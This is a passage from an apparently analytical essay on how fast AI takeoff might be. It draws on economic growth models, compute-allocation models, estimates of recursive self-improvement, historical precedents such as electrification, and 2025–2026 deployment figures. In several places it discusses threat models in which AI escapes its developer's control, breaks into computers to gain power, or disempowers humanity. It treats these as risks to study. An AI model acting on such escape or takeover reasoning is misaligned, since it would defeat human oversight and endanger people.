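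Fast progress also makes it harder to use the intermediate systems. To get much from an AI that can do a fifth of a job, a firm has to divide the work differently between people and software, which typically takes decades. If an AI that can do the whole job arrives three years later, many firms will not finish reorganising for the weaker one, and some may reasonably decide not to start.

Even so, Davidson gave only about a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, excluding its work on AI research, when the first system able to disempower humanity appeared. AI could add $3 trillion by automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected it to be able to do at least 60%, and probably 85%, before it could disempower humanity. For AI to be adding less than $3 trillion at that point, firms would have to leave most of what it could do unused.

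This estimate supports Christiano's claim that AI will be in wide use before it is most dangerous, but it doesn't support a forecast of slow takeoff. In a $100 trillion economy, $3 trillion is about one ordinary year's growth. AI could add that much and still be far from doubling output in four years.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a related model called GATE in 2025. It combines the growth of computing power and the automation of tasks with a model of the whole economy, in which investors decide how much to spend on AI. Investing very quickly is costly in GATE, which slows the building of data centres and other capital. This is different from a delay in adoption, such as a hospital taking three years to trust a program it could already buy. GATE does not model a catastrophe.

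### Customers and researchers compete for compute

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, measures takeoff from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the project's estimate that this would take about a year and a half at full speed. Both milestones are defined by what AI can do, so the estimate includes no adoption delay. On the adoption curve used earlier for American firms, the share using AI would rise from 22% to about 33% over eighteen months.

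The project judges the risk of catastrophe separately. In a worked example about ways to slow AI down, it puts the chance of losing control during a full-speed takeoff at 75%. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model on this example and treats the catastrophe as a monthly risk that rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates. He also reports results for a 25% chance. His results are conditional on the project's judgements being right.

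In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computers between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, research on capability gets 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%. The total amount of compute doubles every six months, and the best models speed up research as they improve. If the laboratory gives capability research a constant share of compute, takeoff lasts T months, where

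2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% / research share).

With a 50% share, takeoff takes 18 months. Halving the share adds only about four months, because research speed rises with the square root of compute and a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

Customers also benefit from that extra growth in compute. The table below compares how much AI they would be using when takeoff ends. It uses the shares from Gan's papers and the formula above, and sets the laboratory's total compute at the start of takeoff to 1.

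| How the laboratory divides its compute | Length of takeoff | Customers' compute as takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed: 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | 18 months | 3.6 |
| Customers give up compute for safety: 50%, 14.8%, 35.2% | 18 months | 2.8 |
| Capability research gives up half its share to safety: 25%, 30%, 45% | 22 months | 5.8 |
| Minimum shares for safety and customers: 7.7%, 25%, 67.3% | 30 months | 21.5 |
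| A year of safety research only, then 12.5%, 87.5%, 0% | 30 months | 0 |

The last two takeoffs are equally long, but in one, customers are using six times as much compute as in the full-speed takeoff, and in the other they are using none. Without customers, the laboratory spends a year on safety and then follows the full-speed path, putting every chip it doesn't need for capability into more safety research. This is very good for safety in the model, where the chance of catastrophe is 8% even if safety research is less productive than Gan's main estimate. But outsiders would get no experience with the systems until takeoff was over. A slower takeoff leads to more deployment only if the laboratory gives customers some of the extra time and compute.

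*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates the effects of taking compute for safety from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when each capability arrives, but it reduces deployment throughout takeoff. Taking it from capability research leaves customers' share unchanged but delays both better models and the end of takeoff, when capability research no longer needs half of the chips.

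For a given reduction in risk, whether customers lose less when compute is taken from them or from capability research depends on how much of the freed compute they could use after takeoff. If they could use all of it, they would benefit a lot from finishing sooner, so they lose less when the compute is taken from them. If they could use less than 63.5% of the laboratory's total, they lose less when more is taken from capability research. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to slow down research in this model, because customers who weren't ready to use the extra chips would lose little by waiting for them.

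The model represents slow adoption only as a limit on the share of compute customers can use. Below that limit, they use every new chip and every better model immediately. In the fourth row of the table, a limit of 45% would reduce customers' compute from 21.5 to 14.4, still four times the full-speed figure. But a real firm might need two years to connect an AI to its accounts, however many chips were free, and the model doesn't include that delay.

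The 45% starting share may also be too high. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at most 27–38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. If a laboratory starts with a smaller share for customers, outsiders may get little of its compute even in a long takeoff.

Competition between laboratories could reduce the share of compute that serves customers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three laboratories that each want to finish first. A laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but bears only part of the danger it creates. Takeoff lasts 18 months when the laboratories compete, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Customers get whatever compute is left after research and safety, and the laboratories ignore the value of serving them when making decisions.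 Real developers need revenue, so the model probably understates how much they care about customers.

The assumption about compute is also less plausible over 69 months. Compute that doubled every six months for that long would grow by a factor of about 2,900, and the formula implies that capability research would receive less than a thousandth of the total. The direction of the result, that laboratories under a common rule would take longer and leave more compute for customers, seems more believable than the number.

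A country acting alone could not gain that much time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind and learns from the leader's discoveries. Based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, Gan sets the model so that the rival would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. The 30-month takeoffs in the table use all twelve of those months.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

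All these takeoffs depend on AI improving AI, and that feedback could strengthen or fade. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson gave the example of one automated researcher that writes a paper a month. Its first three papers double the efficiency of its software, so two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. The feedback strengthens if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

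His evidence came from image classifiers, for which the work needed had slightly less than doubled each time. That result is too close to the threshold, and image classifiers are too different from general AI, for the evidence to settle much. He also thought that waiting for large experiments to finish could hold back even millions of automated researchers, though they might get more from each experiment by finding mistakes in advance or stopping it early.

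Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback with more recent data. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and compute stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. They assume that efficiency has been growing at the same rate as research effort. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

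Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In surveys at Anthropic, staff thought AI made them four times as productive, and 9% per point compounds to about that over 16 points. At that rate, a 4.5-point rise increases research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and productive engineers may still have to wait for experiments. So they conclude that the acceleration isn't yet sustaining itself, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

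This conclusion is reasonable but not secure, because 9% is an average over more than a year. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 19% a point, above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold and came in those eight points, the rate would be 9% again. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, but they also cite an estimate that it falls to a tenth. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold.

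Takeoff could also be fast even if the feedback falls short of the threshold. Developers keep adding people and chips, and AI can make their research go much faster without being able to sustain the acceleration alone. If the feedback did cross the threshold, the acceleration might not last, because AI could quickly improve the parts of training where it is easy to check whether a change works and then have to wait for progress on the rest.

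The model also separates the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. An AI might become very good at making training cheaper while remaining poor at running a warehouse or advising a patient. Its narrow abilities could then accelerate while output did not, and the doubling-time test would not detect the acceleration. The feedback itself doesn't require anyone outside the laboratory to use AI, although some narrow progress would still reach customers, especially in programming and mathematics, and might eventually lead to broader abilities.

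Cunningham and colleagues discuss adoption delays and misaligned AI but include neither in their equations. The equations do include a slower loop in which AI raises output or a company's revenue, and the money buys more computers. Slow adoption could therefore also slow capability, because a laboratory with fewer paying customers has less to spend on its next model. This effect is probably weak at present, because laboratories get much more of their funding from investors who expect future returns than from current revenue. It would become stronger if investors lost patience while progress still depended on larger data centres. Local opposition to data centres could also slow capability, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

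## What economic history shows

The growth models leave out the time firms take to adopt a technology, and the best evidence on that delay comes from earlier technologies. History also provides evidence on whether output growth has ever sped up as abruptly as it would in a fast takeoff, and whether power can change hands before output changes.

### Sudden accelerations in the past

Christiano's general rule is that output will not double in n years unless it has already doubled in 4n years. Kokotajlo tested the rule on historical data in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). He took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which come from a 1998 dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, he worked out how long output had taken to double, then checked whether an earlier doubling, complete before that one began, had taken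 at most four times as long.

He found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The data include very few dates that far back, so AI Impacts extrapolates from the 15,000 years before 10,000 BC, when output grew at a rate that would double it in about 45,000 years. The start of farming around 9000 BC probably explains the faster growth that followed.

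World output sped up gradually enough during the industrial revolution to fit the rule. Christiano has described slow takeoff as something like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Estimates of world output in 4000 BC are mostly guesses about how many people were alive, because nobody recorded output at the time. In commonly used figures, world population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 14 million in 3000 BC, a factor of 3.5, while estimated output grew by a factor of 4.

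The later exception could be due to a small error in the estimates. If output in 10,000 BC is set at 1, the estimates give 2 in 4000 BC and 4 in 3000 BC. If the figure for 4000 BC should be 2.3, which is 15% higher, and growth was steady before and after that date, the earlier doubling took about 5,000 years and the later one about 1,250, so the later doubling would fit the rule. It would take a larger error to remove the older exception, since 45,000 years is nearly twice the limit of 24,000, but the data behind it are even thinner. The published page also has a note from May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the calculation is "temporarily wrong".

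The history of farming suggests that growth can speed up more abruptly than Christiano's rule allows when people start producing things in a completely new way. But it is a weak precedent for how much AI will be in use when dangerous capabilities appear, because farming raised output only where people farmed and could not become powerful in one place while hardly anybody used it.

### Conquest before growth

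European colonial expansion is a more relevant precedent for Kokotajlo's argument that people could lose control of AI while growth is still normal. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans, and from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia they coerced many kingdoms they did not rule. Yet on his graph, world output in 1700 was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and he thinks world growth really picked up around 1850.

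In 1000 AD, it was unclear which culture would dominate the world. Kokotajlo thinks this was fairly clear by 1700, and that other peoples could by then do little to change it. The conquerors did not need an overwhelming advantage. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and the European empires expanded even while fighting each other. If AI repeats this history 10 to 100 times faster, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

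A commenter on the essay objected that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. The commenter gave population figures for individual countries, which seemed more reliable than estimates of world output.

| Population growth per year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.13% | 0.40% | 0.75% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

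*Growth rates calculated from the populations that the commenter listed.*

Even the first British figure was high for its time. The commenter pointed out that growth of 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to 1000 AD would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times. The usual estimates, which the commenter called "kind of made-up", put the increase closer to 50 times.

Kokotajlo replied with figures showing that world output grew by 0.40% a year in the half-century to 1700. Growth had been faster in only one earlier period, the half-century to 1350, and he attributed that to recovery from disasters. So 1700 was the first date at which an observer might have said that a new kind of growth was beginning, and by then the decisive conquests were over. The commenter answered that growth between 1000 and 1500 was unusually fast even if the disasters are counted along with the recovery. Kokotajlo's own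 figures support this. World output grew by about 0.06% a year in the first millennium, 0.10% between 1000 and 1500, and 0.27% between 1500 and 1700.

Kokotajlo conceded that his imagined observer now looked "pretty silly", and that the industrial revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between output and loss of control. He also agreed that the leading countries' output is a better measure than world output, because growth should speed up there first. By the end their views were close. The commenter described a modern equivalent, in which American output doubles in 15 years and then in seven, with strange things clearly happening during those seven years, and did not find it surprising.

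The objection is much stronger for Britain than for Spain. Spain conquered Mexico, but its own population grew hardly any faster between 1500 and 1700 than in the previous five centuries. Population is an imperfect guide to output, but these figures don't suggest that Spain's economy had to take off before it could win an empire.

Kokotajlo himself advised against relying heavily on the analogy between the conquests and AI, and wondered what in it would correspond to an AI with the wrong goals. Epidemics also killed much of the population of the Americas, so the conquests don't show the effect of better technology alone. The conquerors used their ships and guns every day, while the people they defeated mostly had nothing comparable. That resembles a future in which one country or company uses AI far more than its rivals. It is less like one in which a dangerous system appears before anyone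 has deployed AI.

### Why the gains from electricity came late

Steam engines, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning people can use them in most parts of the economy. Firms often have to reorganise before they benefit much, and reorganising takes money and staff time. Measured output can therefore fall at first.

Suppose a firm produces a tenth less for three years while it reorganises, and then a quarter more than it did originally. If 5% of firms start each year, total output is 1.5% below its original level in the third year and doesn't pass that level until the fifth. Faster adoption makes the early drop larger, so if 10% of firms start each year, output in the third year is 3% below its original level.

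The best-documented case is the electric motor in American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) covers its history from 1880 to 1930. In the old factories, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were working, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

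Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This could save power, but fuel or electricity was usually only 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product. In the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor, which let them switch off a group that wasn't in use.

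Factories gained the most from electricity by giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done and run cranes overhead where the drive shafts had been. A breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. In 1901, the engineering professor F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

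Giving each machine its own motor still took decades to become common. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that worked, and toolmakers had to redesign their machines around the motor. Separate motors also needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one, because each had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Most factories that used electric drive before the First World War generated their own power, and many small firms couldn't afford electric drive until utilities offered power. Devine concludes that separate motors became the usual form of electric drive only after the war, more than 30 years after the first factory motor. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

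| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Change over the previous decade | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | +15% | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | +14% | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | +12% | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | +72% | 75 |

*American manufacturing. Devine's figures, with the changes calculated from them.*

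Factories adopted electric drive fastest between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour grew more slowly in that decade than in any other in the table. Output per hour then surged in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 because factories added equipment faster than they increased output, and then it rose by half in ten years.

Electric motors already supplied more than half of the power for factory machinery in 1919, but an economist who looked only at productivity could have missed this. AI could be in similarly wide use without any sign of a takeoff in the output figures. Even the boom of the 1920s would not have come close to passing the doubling-time test, because total manufacturing output rose by 64% over the decade.

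David (1990) used the history of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. He suggested that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". But by his own account, only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899 and electric motors supplied under 5% of the power for factory machinery, so low adoption is enough to explain the missing gains in 1900. The figures for 1919 are better evidence of a delay between adoption and productivity gains.

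The explanation for that delay is plausible but unproven. Nobody collected comprehensive data on how factories arranged their motors, so Devine inferred the timing from engineers' debates, textbooks, machine designs and the growth of the utilities. Much else changed in American industry during the 1920s, and some of the surge must have had other causes.

Some technologies can be adopted without a long reorganisation. When factories switched from water power to steam, they kept the same shafts and much the same layout. An AI that could take over an employee's work without changes to the rest of the office would be more like steam. Using AI to write the same reports a little faster is more like using an electric motor to turn the old shafts, since most of the possible gain would come from no longer needing the reports.

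### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI, like electricity, to have profound effects that take decades to arrive. They divide the process into invention of new methods, innovation (turning them into products), adoption by individuals or firms, and diffusion through society, which may require new laws, norms and ways of organising firms. Each stage takes time, and a better model speeds up only some of them.

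Their case is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on the essay, repeats its example of a sepsis-prediction program that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After that, a hospital will want a long trial before it trusts the next program, even a good one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that widely quoted statistics exaggerate how fast AI has spread. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached a smaller share of adults, 20%, within three years of going on sale, but they cost far more and their owners may have used them for more hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT, which famously gained 100 million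 users in two months, had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

The guide sums this up as "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment here means making an ability available in a product, while diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. The distinction is sound, and it also applies to the share of firms that report using AI. But the usage figures from 2024 and the summer of 2025 are old, and they can't show whether adoption will stay slow as AI improves.

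Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also makes an argument that is more relevant to whether dangerous capabilities will come before wide use. They argue that developers often need lessons from real use before they can make the next improvement. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have needed years of trials on real roads. If most abilities are like driving, AI's capabilities can't get far ahead of its use, and the deployment window should be long.

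But AI may be able to learn some dangerous abilities the way it learned chess, through practice that doesn't require deployment. A developer can build a practice network and check automatically whether an AI has broken into it, so the AI can learn from millions of attempts without any customers, whereas learning to run a hospital ward requires real patients. If this difference holds generally, AI could become dangerous in computer security well before it is useful in most of the economy.

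Software also reaches its users much faster than machinery. A factory owner had to buy motors, wire the building and find a supply of electricity, whereas an AI company can offer a new model to all its customers overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still need time to change how they work. Second Thoughts says the effect might be larger, because AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to existing jobs, and firms that adopt it quickly may drive slower ones out of business. The history of electricity gives some support to the point about competition, since utilities had more success with firms building new plants than with firms that had already paid for their own generators. A company founded around AI likewise has no old system to replace, though it still has to win customers from established companies.

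AI could cause a catastrophe before it is widely adopted, however long adoption takes. To double world output, AI has to change the work of many millions of people, but one group might be enough to misuse it. If 0.1% of the world's eight billion people had access to a tool that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and one in a million of them would try, eight people would have both the means and the intention. With so few users, the tool would barely affect economic growth. A system that escaped its developer's control during testing could cause a catastrophe before it had any customers.

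Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. This is true if deployment includes a single criminal's use and a developer's own experiments, but those can happen within days of a system's completion. The decades-long delays apply to adoption by hospitals, courts and factories. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, similarly disputes that gradual effects show AI is normal, and accepts only that the effects may be gradual "at first".

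Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on slow adoption for safety, but they also recommend testing systems before release, monitoring them, limiting what they can do and building in ways to shut them off. They think this kind of control isn't especially hard. They also expect obstacles in the outside world to limit even an AI capable of recursive self-improvement, although they admit that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. They say their arguments about safety and about the economy are largely separate. The slow spread of the electric motor supports their economic forecast, but it doesn't show that a laboratory will keep control of a system it has just built.

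## How widely AI was used when developers reported dangerous capabilities

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of two danger levels in the company's safety policy. At the time, about a billion people used ChatGPT every week, roughly a fifth of American firms used AI in some form, and the world economy was growing at its usual rate of about 3%. Christiano and Yudkowsky had no such reports to draw on when they debated takeoff speed in 2021. Developers have since reported several dangerous capabilities, and we can look up how widely AI was used each time.

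### The thresholds and the figures for use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High in biology. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it settled on that rating in *Path to Astra* (2026).

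Anthropic has its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and CB-2 covers novel ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

| Reported capability | Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | US firms using AI | OpenAI's revenue, yearly rate | Anthropic's revenue, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology (precaution) | July 2025 | about 700 million | no comparable figure | $13 billion | $5.5 billion |
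| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity (precaution) | February 2026 | 800–900 million | 18–22% | over $20 billion | $19 billion |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | 1 September 2026 | 1.0–1.2 billion | about 22% | $40 billion, or $50 billion* | $68 billion |
| Anthropic: CB-1 but not CB-2 | 22 September 2026 | about 1.2 billion | about 22% | $40 billion, or $50 billion* | $68 billion |

*Yearly rates scale recent revenue up to twelve months. Some figures are from a month or two before or after the date in the row. The asterisk marks a figure from one unnamed source.*

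The user counts come from OpenAI, which publishes them only when they reach round numbers. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists them back to November 2023, when ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. The latest figure, given in December in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), is still "more than 1.2 billion". Google and Meta each claim about a billion users for their own assistants, but those are monthly counts, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026). Adding them to ChatGPT's weekly counts would also count many people two or three times.

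The share of American firms using AI comes from a Census Bureau survey that changed its question in 2025, so earlier percentages aren't comparable with those in the table. OpenAI's count of business customers grew much faster than that share. It passed one million in November 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has over a million business customers using ChatGPT* (2025), and two million by the end of July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI counts customers worldwide, and some of the new ones were presumably firms that already used another company's AI or used ChatGPT without paying.

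Anthropic's revenue is the most reliable series in the table, because the company published it in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has published less. Its finance chief put revenue at $10 billion a quarter, equivalent to $40 billion a year. The $50 billion figure comes from an unnamed source who told Reuters in October what OpenAI was telling investors, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In September, Axios had reported nearly $70 billion, also from unnamed sources. That looks too high, because the October source said OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion only at the end of the year.

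Between the first row and the last, ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a factor of about 1.7 and the two companies' combined revenue by a factor of about six. Most of the people who would ever try a chatbot out of curiosity may have done so by 2025. After that, the main change was in how much work people and firms gave to AI, which user counts barely reflect.

These dates are only a rough guide to when the capabilities appeared. The first two mark precautionary decisions that OpenAI made before it knew whether the models had the abilities in question. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution over biology when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The September date for CB-1 is the release date of one model, and earlier models may have reached the threshold too. In June, Anthropic had already said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

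An error of a few months matters for some columns but not others. Suppose a model with Astra's cybersecurity abilities had existed inside OpenAI six months before the company reported them. The matching figure for ChatGPT users would be about 900 million instead of a billion or more, a small change, but the figure for Anthropic's yearly revenue would be $19 billion instead of $68 billion. We can therefore be fairly confident that hundreds of millions of people were using AI before any developer reported a Critical capability, but much less confident about how deeply businesses depended on it.

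Those people also weren't using the model that crossed the threshold. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to that model's full cyber abilities. The default model for people who didn't pay was GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Luna was the cheap version of a model a generation older than Astra. This is roughly what Christiano predicted.

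How much it supports him depends on what counts as dangerous. All four thresholds concern weapons or computer attacks, and a model could cross all of them without being able to take control from people. Breaking into computers would help an AI escape its developer, but it would still need a way to get and keep power. If an attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage counts as a catastrophe, the deployment window may have closed in September 2026, when a billion people were using AI. If only a loss of human control counts, the window is probably still open, and the last row of the table will change before it closes.

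### AI's share of world output

The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Total growth over the three years would be 10%. For output to double over the four years from 2025 to 2028, it would have to grow by 81% in 2028 alone.

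The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was about 0.015% of that in the summer of 2025, 0.03% in early 2026 and 0.09–0.10% in September 2026. Anthropic's prospectus gives the value of knowledge work as more than $40 trillion a year, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), though a company selling shares had reason to make that figure large. The two companies' September 2026 revenue was under 0.3% of even this smaller total.

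Revenue is a rough measure of AI's contribution. This figure leaves out Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. It also includes money that OpenAI and Anthropic pass on to cloud companies and chipmakers, which statisticians credit to those suppliers. And a customer who pays $20 may get work worth $200. But AI's actual share would have to be ten times higher than the revenue share to reach 1% of world output.

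The contribution to growth is even smaller. The two companies' revenue rose by $90–100 billion in a year, less than 0.1% of world output.

Building data centres has had a larger economic effect than selling AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware (2026). The increase is about 0.26% of world output, though not all of it is for AI. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor keeping world growth near 3%, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026). This investment offset the damage from a war in the Middle East that had pushed oil above $100 a barrel. AI was therefore already adding to measured growth in 2026, but mostly through spending on buildings, chips and power lines, which counts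 as output whether or not anybody uses the AI that runs on them.

AI's share of output would also be tiny and growing very fast in the years before a fast takeoff. The two companies' revenue grew about sixfold in a year. In Christiano's simple sum, if AI output grows that fast, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output reaches a quarter of human output. Starting from 0.09% of total output, AI would reach that point in a little over three years, around the end of 2029. Total output would have grown by only about 40% in the four years before then, even counting ordinary growth of 3% a year, so takeoff would be fast by the doubling-time test.

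I doubt anyone should expect this, because revenue isn't output and sixfold growth is already slowing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only 1.5-fold between the second and third. The company warned that customers might cut spending or switch to cheaper models. Still, AI's small share of world output in 2026 is no evidence for a slow takeoff. If anything, someone hoping for a four-year doubling first should want AI's share to be larger by now, or its growth slower.

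### Why a billion users barely show up in output

OpenAI's revenue of $40 billion a year, including what businesses pay, comes to about $33 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. World output per person is nearly $15,000. Only about 100 million of those users pay, and output figures mostly leave out what the rest get for free. A student may gain a lot from having ChatGPT explain a proof, for example, but there is no sale to record.

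Time saved at work would raise output if people used it to produce more. Suppose every weekly user saved an hour of paid work a week, which is generous, since many of them are students or use it at home. They would save 1.2 billion of the roughly 140 billion hours that the world's workers put in each week. If all the saved time went into equally useful work, output would be about 0.9% higher. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is a little over 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. World growth fell by twice that between 2025 and 2026 for other reasons.

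More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026). That minimum is less than a hundredth of one per cent of each company's revenue, which is several billion dollars a year. Spending was also concentrated, with almost a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue coming from two customers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). But existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, so their use was growing quickly from a low base.

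For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey asked companies about their progress with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share could stay flat even if gains grew at firms that already had some, and competition can pass gains on to customers rather than adding to profit. The survey suggests that many firms moved from trials to regular use during the year without yet earning anything they could identify from it.

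Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan described their study in September 2026.

Part of the gap could come from work that AI didn't speed up, such as testing, reviewing and deciding what to build. Suppose writing code takes a fraction s of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30% if

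s/2.8 + (1 − s) = 1/1.3,

which gives s ≈ 0.36. Under these assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. (This takes the study's upper figure for activity. A smaller rise in activity would imply a larger s.) The missing downloads need a different explanation, since no amount of faster production gives people more hours in which to use apps.

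The effect could still grow. Factories that installed electric motors also waited years for most of the benefit, and an AI that could test, review and choose projects, not just write code, would remove the bottleneck in the calculation above. But AI can reach a billion people and most large companies while world output stays on its previous trend, because reach grows whenever someone tries a product, while output grows only when the whole chain of work around it gets faster and customers want the result.

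### Scoring the 2021 predictions

Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex would start below $10 million a year and double every year, which people can now check. Doubling from $10 million in September 2021 gives $160 million by the autumn of 2025 and $320 million by the autumn of 2026.

The real figures are far higher. Claude Code, a programming tool Anthropic launched in 2025, was earning at a rate of almost $1 billion a year by that October, according to a Reuters source cited by Inc. Russia (2025). This one product from a rival company was earning about six times Christiano's figure. To reach that level from $10 million, revenue would have had to more than triple each year instead of doubling. Anthropic's overall revenue has since grown about twelvefold. If Claude Code brought in only a tenth of that revenue by September 2026, its share would be nearly $7 billion, more than 20 times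 what Christiano's guess implies.

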